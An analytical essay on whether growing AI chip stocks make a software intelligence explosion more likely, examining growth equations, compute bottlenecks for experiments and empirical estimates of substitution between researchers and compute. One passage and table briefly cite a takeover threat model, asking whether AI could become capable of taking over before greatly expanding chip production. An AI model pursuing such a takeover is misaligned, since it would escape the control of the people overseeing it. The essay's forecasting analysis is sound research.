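In the slowest of these explosions, growing hardware cuts the waiting time almost in half. In the fastest, it saves less than a week.

How much growing hardware speeds up software progress also depends on the other parameters. Chan and colleagues average earlier estimates from three areas of AI research to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and start from a first doubling of 4.5 months. On fixed hardware, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. If hardware tripled every year, the same equation gives about 8 months. Growing hardware makes more difference here than in the median example because the process starts more slowly, which gives the chip stock time to grow, and because the higher λ increases the effect of each new chip. But a λ above 1 means that doubling the research effort more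 than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers partly repeat each other's work.

Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 already includes a reduction for fixed hardware, so a scenario with a growing chip stock should arguably start from a higher r. The example uses the same r in both versions so that the whole difference between them comes from new chips adding to labour and experiments.

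### A larger stock and a growing stock

Having more chips than expected when a company automates AI research affects progress differently from adding chips afterwards. If the stock is twice as large from the start and then stays fixed, software improves 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast at any given software level. As in the toy model, the larger stock doesn't change whether progress accelerates.

In the example with r at 0.6, doubling the chip stock at the start gives about 14.7 doublings of software in the first year, 4.5 in the second and 2.8 in the third, compared with 12.2, 4.3 and 2.7 for the smaller fixed stock. Most of the benefit comes in the first year, and the total gain never exceeds three doublings of software, or a factor of eight. By the third year, the laboratory is progressing hardly any faster than it would have with the smaller stock, because it has already used up more of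 the easy ideas.

A growing stock repeats this gain. Each doubling of hardware eventually adds three doublings of software. A stock that triples every year doubles about 1.58 times a year, so in the long run software doubles about 4.75 times a year. If the company stopped adding chips, it would keep the software it had gained, but the doubling times would start to lengthen again, as they do on fixed hardware.

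In a short explosion, the chips already in use when AI automates research can matter more than those added later. With r at 1.2, doubling the starting stock brings the singularity forward from 10.8 months to about 7.1, whereas tripling the stock every year brings it forward only to 8.5. A stock that triples every year takes about seven and a half months to double, so for most of the explosion it is smaller than one that started twice as large.

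### Limits of the equation

No real system will reach the singularities in these examples. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested models of this type against growth rates of a few percent a year, far slower than software that doubles 32 times a year. The equation also treats progress as continuous, so each improvement contributes to research the moment it exists. Ord emphasises that a real feedback loop takes time, because researchers have to find an improvement and build it into a new system before that system can contribute. If this *generation time* has a minimum length, only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, so software cannot become infinite, no matter how large each improvement is or how many chips are added.

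Training new models is one such delay. Training runs can last three months or more, while software in the examples starts out doubling every 11 days. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which the company uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs instead of improving models. In the example with r at 1.2, this adjustment would delay the fixed-hardware singularity from 10.8 months to about 11.4, and it barely changes their main forecast. But the test assumes that training can keep getting shorter, which Ord doubts.

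The ceiling on software is probably the more important omission. In Davidson and Houlden's full simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. After that, progress on fixed hardware slows down. Additional chips would still speed it up, as in the example with r at 0.6, which the simulation reaches halfway to the ceiling. But the long-run pace of software progress that a given rate of chip growth can support falls with r. It drops from 4.75 doublings a year at the halfway point to 2.1 when r reaches 0.4, two-thirds of the way up, and to zero at the ceiling.

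## Whether hardware growth makes an explosion more likely or only faster

In the growth equation, the condition for an explosion is that r is above 1. New chips make an explosion happen sooner but don't change this condition. This seems to conflict with Eth and Davidson's caveat that an intelligence explosion "may be even more likely" than their analysis implies, because the hardware stock will probably keep growing.

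### The argument from exponential growth

There is a short argument that Eth and Davidson are wrong. Effective compute is software multiplied by hardware, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. AI already grows exponentially at a steady rate, so an explosion requires this combined rate to keep rising. Hardware that triples every year adds the same amount to the combined rate each year, so any rise must come from software.

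Suppose that software doubles 4 times a year and hardware doubles 1.6 times. Effective compute then doubles 5.6 times a year instead of 4, but the pace is constant with or without hardware growth. Now suppose that software doubles 4 times in the first year, 8 in the second and 16 in the third. With the same hardware growth, effective compute doubles 5.6, 9.6 and 17.6 times, but the pace would rise even without that growth. Steady hardware growth therefore seems to make progress faster without affecting whether it accelerates. Hardware could cause an explosion only if its own growth accelerated, for instance because AI sped up chip production.

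The product of two exponentials is exponential, but the example assumes that software grows at the same rate whether or not the chip stock grows. Companies use chips to run AI researchers and test their ideas, so software's growth rate depends on hardware. Software may therefore not grow exponentially while the chip stock is growing.

### When new chips make software accelerate

In the growth equation, if r is below 1, software progress always slows down when hardware is fixed, but when hardware is growing, it speeds up if it starts below its long-run rate.

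Growing hardware can turn a slowdown in software progress into several years of acceleration. Suppose r is 0.95, λ is 0.6 and α is 0.5, and software progress starts at 32 doublings a year under full automation. On fixed hardware, the pace falls to about 24 doublings a year after one year and 16 after three. If hardware triples every year, the pace instead rises to about 41 after one year and 54 after three, and approaches 60.

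If r is below 1, software progress accelerates for some years before settling at a steady pace, so the argument from exponential growth holds only in the long run. If r is exactly 1, the argument fails even in the long run, because software progress keeps accelerating for as long as the chip stock grows.

r is very unlikely to be exactly 1, so the practical question is how far below 1 it can be while new chips still make progress accelerate from the start. The answer depends on how fast software improves right after full automation. The table assumes that hardware triples every year and that software doubled four times a year before automation. The last column also assumes that r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1.

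| Initial speed-up from full automation | Software doublings a year at the start | Lowest r at which progress speeds up | Chance that r lies between this value and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 | 0.72 | 15% |
| 8 times | 32 | 0.91 | 4% |
| 32 times | 128 | 0.98 | 1% |

If any acceleration after full automation counts as an explosion, growing hardware raises the probability of one from 58% to about 63% in the middle case. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, since they depend on a rough range for r and hold λ and α fixed. But they suggest that Eth and Davidson's claim can be true even if hardware growth changes the probability only slightly. The effect is largest when automation speeds up research only a little, because slower progress uses up fewer easy ideas while the new chips arrive.

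A limit on how much software can improve would shorten the acceleration. Suppose r starts at 0.95 and falls evenly to zero over 36 doublings, which is around the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for the improvement remaining. The acceleration lasts until r falls too low to sustain it, which takes less than three weeks if software starts at 32 doublings a year and about nine months if it starts at eight.

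Growing hardware also makes an explosion harder to recognise. Ord warns that measurements over a limited period cannot establish whether growth is heading for a singularity. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% are compatible with a path that never reaches one. After full automation, a rising pace of software progress could be due to an r above 1 or just to new chips. With λ at 0.6 and hardware tripling every year, new chips alone can raise the pace by at most 93% a year. A faster rise would point to an r above 1, but a slower one could have either cause.

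### What counts as an explosion

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence explosion" means. People often describe it as intelligence producing more intelligence. By that definition, extra chips make an explosion easier to start, because they let the feedback loop work even if AI researchers are rather inefficient. The usual reply is that such loops are common and rarely explosive. Computer companies design new machines on their existing ones, and power stations run on some of their own electricity. A software explosion is unusual because better software would make progress accelerate even if no other input grew.

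Another objection is that better AI would help build more chips, which would produce still better AI. Defenders of the argument from exponential growth respond that this is a different explosion with a much slower feedback loop.

Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the question a great deal. If a software explosion is acceleration that would happen even on fixed hardware, actual hardware growth cannot affect whether that condition is met. Eth and Davidson define a *software* intelligence explosion this way, but their caveat is about an intelligence explosion in general, which they describe as a period of very rapid and accelerating progress that leads to significantly superhuman AI. Progress could fit this description without accelerating forever or being caused by software alone.

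Other definitions give different answers. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities becoming infinite in finite time. Chan and colleagues define it by its pace. The AI safety researchers Greenblatt and Mallen suggest asking whether AI could become capable of taking over before it has increased the production of computing power more than tenfold. Such an increase would require new chip factories, which take a long time to build. It would also make the developer dependent on other companies and show the world how powerful its AI had become.

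| What "explosion" means | Does exponential hardware growth make it more likely? |
|---|---|
| Software would accelerate even on fixed hardware | No, by definition |
| Software becomes infinite in finite time | No, this still requires r above 1 |
| Software keeps accelerating indefinitely | Only if r is exactly 1 |
| Software accelerates for a while after full automation | Yes, if r is a little below 1 |
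| Software progress exceeds a set multiple of its earlier pace | Yes |
| AI becomes capable of taking over before it greatly increases chip production | Yes, because chips already on order help it get there |

In the example with r at 0.95, software starts at 32 doublings a year. If an explosion is defined as ten times the earlier pace, software has to reach 40. It never does on fixed hardware, but it does after about ten months if hardware triples every year.

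Definitions that require faster-than-exponential growth can also give different answers depending on how one measures AI. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The conclusion that exponential hardware growth cannot create a singularity depends less on the choice of measure than the conclusion that it can cause a temporary acceleration, because if a quantity becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite at the same date.

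For many practical purposes, the speed of growth matters more than whether it is faster than exponential. Ord points out that if AI made progress ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of advances at the human pace. This would bring many of the dangers of an explosion. New chips would add to these dangers even if r were well below 1.

### Whether new chips could change r

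So far, r has been the same with fixed and growing hardware. If growing hardware raised r from below 1 to above 1, it would make an explosion more likely under every growth-based definition except the one that specifies fixed hardware.

A larger stock of chips might make an explosion more likely by making new ideas available, such as scale-dependent algorithms that are useless in small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that an explosion may be less likely without growing training compute for this reason, but describes the evidence as shaky and the net effect as unclear.

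However, new ideas would not necessarily raise r. Suppose each doubling of the chip stock makes enough new ideas available to offset the difficulty added by half a doubling of software. The factor S^(−β) in the growth equation then becomes S^(−β) × C^(β/2). This raises the exponent on hardware, so each new chip speeds up progress more. The exponent on software is unchanged, so whether progress accelerates by itself still depends on whether λα is greater than β.

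Raising the ceiling on software could have a small effect on r. If r starts at 1.2 and falls evenly to zero over 36 doublings, it stays above 1 for the first six doublings. If a larger stock of chips raised the ceiling by one doubling, r would stay above 1 for only a sixth of a doubling longer.

Estimates of r may be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because they come from years when the chip stock was growing. Correcting them would lower the estimated chance of an explosion on fixed hardware. The correction alone would not show that renewed hardware growth would raise that chance again, because chips that arrive from outside the feedback loop speed up software in a different way from AI researchers who become more productive as software improves.

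### Tadepalli's two conditions

All these calculations assume that AI can already do every research task. In Tadepalli's model, AI instead takes over a growing share of the tasks while humans do the rest. That share is AI's *capability*. AI's *efficiency* is its output per unit of computing power on those tasks, so doing the same task better counts as efficiency.

The tasks are hard to substitute for one another, so the ones that only humans can do limit the whole project. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output cannot exceed:

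L ÷ (human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers, and σ measures how easily output on one task can replace output on another. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.6. With that exponent, AI can raise research output to at most about 6 times what the humans would achieve alone if humans have to do half the tasks, and about 370 times if they have to do a tenth.

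For a software explosion in this model, two returns must both be above 1:

- *Efficiency returns* are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. This is r, applied to the computing power needed to run AI.
- *Capability returns* are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research doubles.

If efficiency improves fast enough but capability does not, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can do, but the tasks that still require humans limit overall progress. If capability improves fast enough but efficiency does not, a fixed stock of chips is spread over more and more tasks without supplying much more labour.

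Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07 by comparing the growth in AI's efficiency on fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in the research workforce, about 2.4-fold a year.

Capability is harder to observe, so Tadepalli infers it from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The evaluation organisation METR measures this length by the time each task takes a skilled human. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, Tadepalli estimates that with each doubling, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the work it could not do before. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

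Both central estimates are above 1, but the 95% ranges are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges meant to reflect the published evidence. With hardware fixed, software exploded in 49% of them. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten.

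### Growing hardware in the task model

Tadepalli keeps the hardware stock fixed, so the effects of growing hardware must be inferred from the model's equations. Doubling the chips doubles the supply of AI labour, just as doubling efficiency does, but it does not change which tasks AI can do. The benefit of new chips therefore depends on how close research already is to the limit set by tasks only humans can do.

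The table shows this for a laboratory where humans must do a tenth of the tasks. It gives research output as a multiple of what the human researchers would achieve alone.

| AI labour for each unit of human labour | Research output | Output with twice the chips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68 | 104 | 52% |
| 1,000 | 207 | 248 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 315 | 332 | 5% |

The first doubling raises output a great deal. But by 10,000 units of AI labour, output is close to its limit of about 370, and more chips add little until AI can do more of the tasks.

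In the long run, the effect of exponential hardware growth depends on which conditions hold. The following results assume that the number of human researchers stays the same:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations | Fixed hardware | Growing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | Explosion | Earlier explosion |
| Capability only | 37% | Progress slows | Progress settles at a steady exponential rate |
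| Efficiency only | 7% | Progress slows | Progress still slows in the end |
| Neither | 7% | Progress slows | Progress still slows in the end |

Growing hardware does not raise the share of simulations with an explosion in Tadepalli's sense above 49%, because his definition requires acceleration that would continue without any growth in chips or human researchers. But in another 37% of simulations, software progress would fizzle out without hardware growth, and with it progress continues exponentially. With efficiency returns of 0.8, for example, efficiency eventually doubles four times for every doubling of the chip stock. The growth equation gives eight doublings of software at the same r, because it also includes the extra experiments that new chips allow.

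In the remaining 14%, AI takes over human tasks too slowly. New chips may speed up progress for a while, but eventually AI labour outgrows what the human researchers can keep up with. Hiring more researchers would raise this limit proportionally, while adding chips would hardly affect it.

In the model, humans always keep some share of the tasks. If AI took over those too, the limit would disappear, and an explosion would depend only on whether efficiency returns are above 1, as they are in 56% of the simulations. In the other 44%, growing hardware would turn the fizzle into steady growth.

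These results probably understate how much AI research depends on chips. Tadepalli counts only the computing power needed to run AI researchers, leaving out what their experiments need, and calls this omission a critical limitation. A laboratory could meet both conditions and still have too few chips to test its ideas.

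## Whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that AI researchers would soon run short of chips to test their ideas on. Once a company was learning as much as it could from its experiments, more researchers would add nothing. Progress would then slow, because each improvement takes more experiments than the last.

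The growth equation sets σ, the elasticity of substitution, to 1, so enough labour can always make up for a lack of chips. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to what labour can do alone.

### The ceiling on fixed hardware

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function:

R = [α × L^ρ + (1−α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

The other symbols mean the same as in the growth equation, and C is the hardware used for experiments. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises costs will increase its experiment compute per researcher by σ percent. When σ is near 0, labour and experiments are useful only in a fixed proportion, so ten times as many researchers achieve nothing extra without more experiments. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α), as in the growth equation. When σ is above 1, either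 input can largely replace the other.

Tom Davidson's 2025 note for Forethought gives an example where ρ is −0.2, so σ is about 0.83, and labour and experiments have equal weights. Both inputs start at 1. If labour grows without limit while experiments stay at 1, L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves R = 0.5^(−5) = 32. Davidson treats the pace of software progress as proportional to R, so even unlimited labour could make progress at most 32 times as fast.

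The ceiling rises in proportion to the hardware. With three times as much hardware for experiments, it is 96 times the original pace:

| Research labour | Pace with original hardware | Pace with three times the experiment hardware | Effect of the new hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1× | 1.7× | 1.7× |
| 10× | 2.8× | 5.3× | 1.9× |
| 100× | 6.0× | 12.8× | 2.1× |
| 1,000× | 10.4× | 24.6× | 2.4× |
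| 1,000,000× | 23.6× | 65.8× | 2.8× |
| Unlimited | 32× | 96× | 3× |

New chips for experiments become more valuable as labour becomes abundant, unlike new chips in Tadepalli's task model, which become less valuable. If a company triples its whole stock of chips, the number of AI researchers also triples, so R exactly triples whatever the value of σ.

Davidson's example leaves out duplicated effort. If the pace of progress instead rises with R^0.6, as in the earlier examples, the ceiling is only 8 times the original pace, or about 15 times if the hardware triples.

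Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy imply even lower limits. Researchers at Epoch AI have cited a value of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would limit the speed-up to about sixfold. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth usually use values of σ between 0.5 and 0.67 for substitution between tasks. If the same values applied to labour and experiments, the limit would be two- to fourfold.

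Davidson thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and doubts even one below 30. With unlimited labour, a company could design every experiment carefully, run it at the smallest useful scale, stop it as soon as it looked unpromising and make all its code more efficient. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to save on machinery. Manufacturing estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.

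Short-run estimates may be too low for another reason, which Davidson takes from the economist Chad Jones. A sudden influx of workers is hard to use well with existing methods, but over time companies invent methods that suit the new mix of inputs, so substitution looks easier over decades than over a year. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days or weeks.

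### One slow researcher

The 32-fold ceiling also depends on the starting point. Suppose an AI company had today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than other people. Davidson's formula, again with equal weights, would imply that unlimited labour could make the company's progress at most 32 times as fast. A company with 1,000 ordinary researchers has 10,000 times as much labour as Bob's, yet by this calculation it would progress only about 15 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

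If we start the same curve at the larger company instead, Bob is about 650 times slower than his competitors, and the ceiling is about 21,000 times his pace. The two calculations conflict because equal weights cannot be right for both companies. The weight α describes how much labour counts at the starting point, and it should be much higher for Bob's company, where most chips sit idle because nobody has time to write experiments for them.

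The example is consistent with the formula, but it shows that the 32-fold figure applies only if shortages of labour and compute hold back today's companies about equally. There is some reason to think so, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and those researchers keep asking for more compute.

Spending gives a more precise indication, because in a competitive market each input's share of spending should match its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending, with a range from 59% to 75%. That would put the labour weight at about a third instead of a half. The table shows how much this matters:

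| σ | Ceiling if labour's weight is 1/3 | Ceiling if it is 1/2 | Ceiling if it is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 3× | 6× | 16× |
| 0.83 | 8× | 32× | 243× |
| 0.91 | 58× | 1,024× | 59,049× |

Nobody knows either number well enough to choose a cell in this table, so the ceiling is not much use as a forecast.

A stronger version of the Bob objection draws on historical data. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew roughly 100-million-fold, while research labour grew a thousand- to ten-thousandfold. Compute per researcher therefore grew at least 10,000-fold and perhaps 100,000-fold. With σ at 0.83, a 100,000-fold increase should have cut the ratio of spending on compute to spending on researchers to a tenth of its 2012 level. If companies now spend twice as much on compute as on researchers, they would have had to spend 20 times as much on compute as on researchers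 in 2012, even though AI research needed far less computing power then. This suggests either that σ is higher than 0.83 or that research depends on something that has grown much less than compute, such as the number of very large experiments.

### When hardware alone limits research

If σ is below 1 and AI labour becomes abundant enough, R depends only on the hardware available for experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual argument for an explosion then fails, however high the returns to research. With R proportional to C, the growth equation becomes:

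growth rate of software ∝ C^λ × S^(−β)

Better software no longer speeds up research, because it adds only labour, which is already abundant. Each improvement still uses up some of the easier ideas, so on fixed hardware each doubling of software takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β at 0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer, whereas the same β led to an explosion when σ was 1.

Growing hardware turns the slowdown into steady growth. As in the earlier case with r below 1, software settles at the rate where new chips exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

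g_S = (λ/β) × g_C

Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the "return to research" and show that dividing the growth rate of software by that of research effort gives an estimate of it. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, each doubling of hardware eventually brings 2.4 doublings of software. If the stock of chips triples every year, software doubles about 3.8 times a year, slightly less than the four doublings a year assumed before automation. This growth lasts only while the stock of chips keeps growing, so it is not a self-sustaining acceleration.

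Progress can stop accelerating long before it reaches the ceiling. When σ is below 1, the effective weight of labour, meaning the percentage by which R rises when labour rises by 1%, falls as labour becomes abundant. In Davidson's example, it falls from 0.5 to about 0.2 if full automation increases research labour 900-fold. Since r is proportional to this weight, an r of 1.2 becomes about 0.5, and software progress on fixed hardware slows down from the start. An r of 3 becomes about 1.2, so progress still accelerates for a while.

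Compute bottlenecks look more serious than Davidson suggests. He argues that a ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown more than 1,000-fold. The difference in speed is moderate at first. With 100 times the labour, progress is 6 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 10 times as fast if ρ is 0. But whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the slope of the curve relating speed to labour, which flattens much earlier.

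If a company divides new chips between AI researchers and experiments in the same proportions as before, both grow by the same proportion, so the new chips do not restore the weight of labour. A company with too many AI researchers could move some of their chips to experiments, but if the two uses had equal shares, this could at most double the hardware for experiments.

### Evidence from four AI companies

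Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research directly from how four companies changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. The data run through 2024, starting in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for DeepSeek. The regressions use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the stated years add up to only 25.

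Companies rarely publish the necessary figures, so the study relies on several approximations:

- *Labour* is each company's total headcount, including staff who do no research.
- *Wages* come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.
- *The price of compute* is the rental price per unit of computation on the chips that each company was probably using.
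- *Research compute* is one-third of the company's estimated training compute in every year. The ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Over these years, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, yet companies spent a rising share of their budgets on it. That share should have fallen if the two inputs were hard to substitute for each other. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 after allowing for errors in the data). By this estimate, labour can largely replace compute.

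Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. These experiments have become more expensive as training runs have grown, and companies have spent more on them anyway, as one would expect if researchers cannot do without them. With this change, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for data errors. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour and experiments are useful only in fixed proportion.

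In the model, whether software can explode on fixed hardware depends heavily on which estimate is right. With σ above 1, it explodes if λ/β is above 1. With σ below 1, it explodes only if β is negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. If β were negative, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

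Neither estimate is very reliable. The higher one falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but with a σ below 1, the speed-up from unlimited labour has a limit. At 0.89 with equal weights, that limit would be roughly 300-fold.

A more basic problem with the low estimate is that it assumes research compute is always a third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the regression, so it explains nearly all the variation in compute per employee. This leaves little for prices to explain and tends to push the estimate of σ towards zero.

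Even the ratio for OpenAI in 2024 is uncertain. Denain and Wu's figures imply that the company spent about nine times as much on its other research computing as on final training runs. The press report probably counted some experimental computing as training. An error of constant size would not affect the estimates of σ, but a change in the ratio over the years would.

No later study seems to have settled the matter. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They conclude that a software intelligence explosion is probably impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but that nobody knows whether experiments do need this.

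### Large experiments and small ones

A growing stock of AI chips may not relieve a shortage of experiments at all if only near-frontier experiments are useful.

Suppose a company runs 500 useful experiments a year, each using 1% as much compute as its largest training run. If its hardware stock triples and it makes its largest training run three times as large, each useful experiment also takes three times as much compute, so the company can still run only 500 a year. Better software does not raise that number either if the company uses it to train a more capable model with the same compute, because experiments on that model still take 1% of the largest run's compute.

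| What a useful experiment requires | Experiments a year after hardware triples | After software also doubles | Software progress once labour is abundant and σ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the largest training run, which grows with the stock | 500 | 500 | Slows down, even with growing hardware |
| A fixed amount of compute | 1,500 | 1,500 | Settles at λ/β times the growth rate of hardware |
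| A model of fixed ability, which better software makes cheaper to train | 1,500 | 3,000 | Accelerates if λ/β is above 1, even on fixed hardware |

In the top row, AI would still improve because larger training runs produce better models, but new chips would not help the search for better algorithms. The company could avoid this by keeping its largest training run at the same size and using the new chips for experiments. It could then run 1,500 near-frontier experiments a year, but would give up the more capable model that a larger run could produce.

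In the bottom row, better software lets the company run both more AI researchers and more experiments on the same chips. Both inputs are proportional to S × C, so R is too, whatever the values of σ and α. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ−β) × C^λ, as in Ord's model. An explosion now requires λ/β to be above 1, which is easier to meet than the requirement that r be above 1. In the earlier example, with β at 0.5 and r at 0.6, software progress slowed down on fixed hardware. The same parameters give a λ/β of 1.2, so they produce an explosion when better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs.

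The compute needed per experiment may fall more slowly than the compute needed per unit of AI labour. Many experiments consist of training models, while the compute needed for AI labour depends on how efficiently models run. Suppose that whenever software doubles, the number of experiments the same chips can run rises by only a factor of 2^η, with η below 1. The scarcer input limits progress in the long run, so software accelerates if λη exceeds β. With λ at 0.6, η must exceed 0.42 if β is 0.25, and 0.83 if β is 0.5.

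Davidson argues that near-frontier experiments cannot be essential to progress. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the decade to 2025, yet progress did not slow down. This seems to be good evidence against a σ near zero, at which more researchers could not have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew a great deal over the same period. Part of the fall may also reflect computing power that was never available to the leading companies.

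Small experiments are informative if researchers can use them to predict what will happen at larger scales. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and might learn to do this better. If experiments at a thousandth of the usual size were equally informative, a company could run 1,000 times as many. In the case shown in the top row of the table, however, this would be a one-time gain unless extrapolation methods kept improving as training runs grew. Scale-dependent algorithms would be even harder to find this way.

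Some kinds of software research probably depend more on compute than others. A better prompt or a tool built around a finished model may need only modest tests, while a new model design may need a very large training run. Davidson expects companies to shift towards whichever kinds make the best use of abundant labour, so a bottleneck would stop progress only if it affected all of them. This is reasonable for the start of an intelligence explosion but less convincing later, when companies may have used up the improvements that need little compute.

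After weighing these arguments, Davidson estimated that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. He gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Better judgement in place of more experiments

The estimates of σ from other industries describe what happens when companies hire more workers, not smarter or faster ones. A smarter researcher may need fewer experiments to reach the same result. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

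In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this with small-scale experiments. They gave AI models eight research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, with up to 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while another AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

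The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The total stock of AI chips doubles about every seven months, so if the trend held in frontier research, better judgement would do more than new chips to ease the shortage of compute for experiments. But companies trained these models with growing amounts of hardware, so the trend does not show how fast judgement would improve through better software alone.

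Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could replace experiments. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it 1.38 times as efficient with compute, but the confidence interval ran from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped. The total cost rose by 53%.

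Predicting the result of an experiment can save the compute needed to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. They compared the models with a simple guess that each score would equal the previous one. The best models closed about half the gap between the accuracy of that guess and the accuracy that random variation allows.

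These results may not apply to frontier research. Every task had a fast, reliable score, and when the researchers withheld it on four tasks, the models' efficiency roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 final submissions contained a component that was new to the literature. The experiments also ran one after another on one chip, so doubling efficiency meant reaching the same score in half the time, not with half as many chips. Finally, experiments that fit on one chip are weak evidence about whether frontier research needs experiments near frontier scale.

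Some AI systems still seem closer to Bob's position, with more compute than they can use well. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports a test in which an AI agent repeated eight research tasks on much faster chips. Its papers did not consistently improve, and their average score from an automated reviewer fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. The study concludes that the agent was limited by its ability to design experiments, not by a lack of compute. New chips would do little for such a system until it got better at designing experiments.

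Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning different compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves AI software. This would avoid inferring σ from wages and rental prices. They also suggest testing whether algorithms found in small experiments still work in large training runs. A full test would need enough compute for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it.

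## How much past software progress depended on growing hardware

Estimates of r may be too high for a world with fixed hardware, because AI companies were buying chips as well as hiring researchers during the years the estimates cover. Dividing the growth of software by the growth of the research workforce attributes all progress to researchers, including any that new chips made possible. New chips allow more experiments and research at untried scales, and can make existing methods more valuable as training runs grow.

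### Sharing the credit between researchers and chips

Ho and Whitfill estimate that between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute spending about 3.7-fold, while the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. Training efficiency therefore doubled about 1.3 times for each doubling of staff. Taken at face value, this gives an r of 1.3, which is high enough for an explosion.

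In the growth equation, however, software grows at a steady rate only if the whole research input grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding improvements:

β × g_S = λ × [α × g_L + (1−α) × g_C]

Here g_L is the growth rate of research labour and g_C that of the hardware used for experiments. Since r is λα/β, this gives:

r = α × g_S / [α × g_L + (1−α) × g_C]

If labour and experimental compute have equal weights, OpenAI's figures imply an r of about 0.5 instead of 1.3. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, which is Ho and Whitfill's central guess, r is about 0.3. Attributing all the progress to researchers would then overstate r by a factor of 2.5 to 4.

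These lower figures could be too low. OpenAI's researchers also build on ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academic research would reduce the estimated growth of inputs and so raise r. The calculation also assumes that software improved at a constant rate, but the arrival of reasoning models may have sped up progress.

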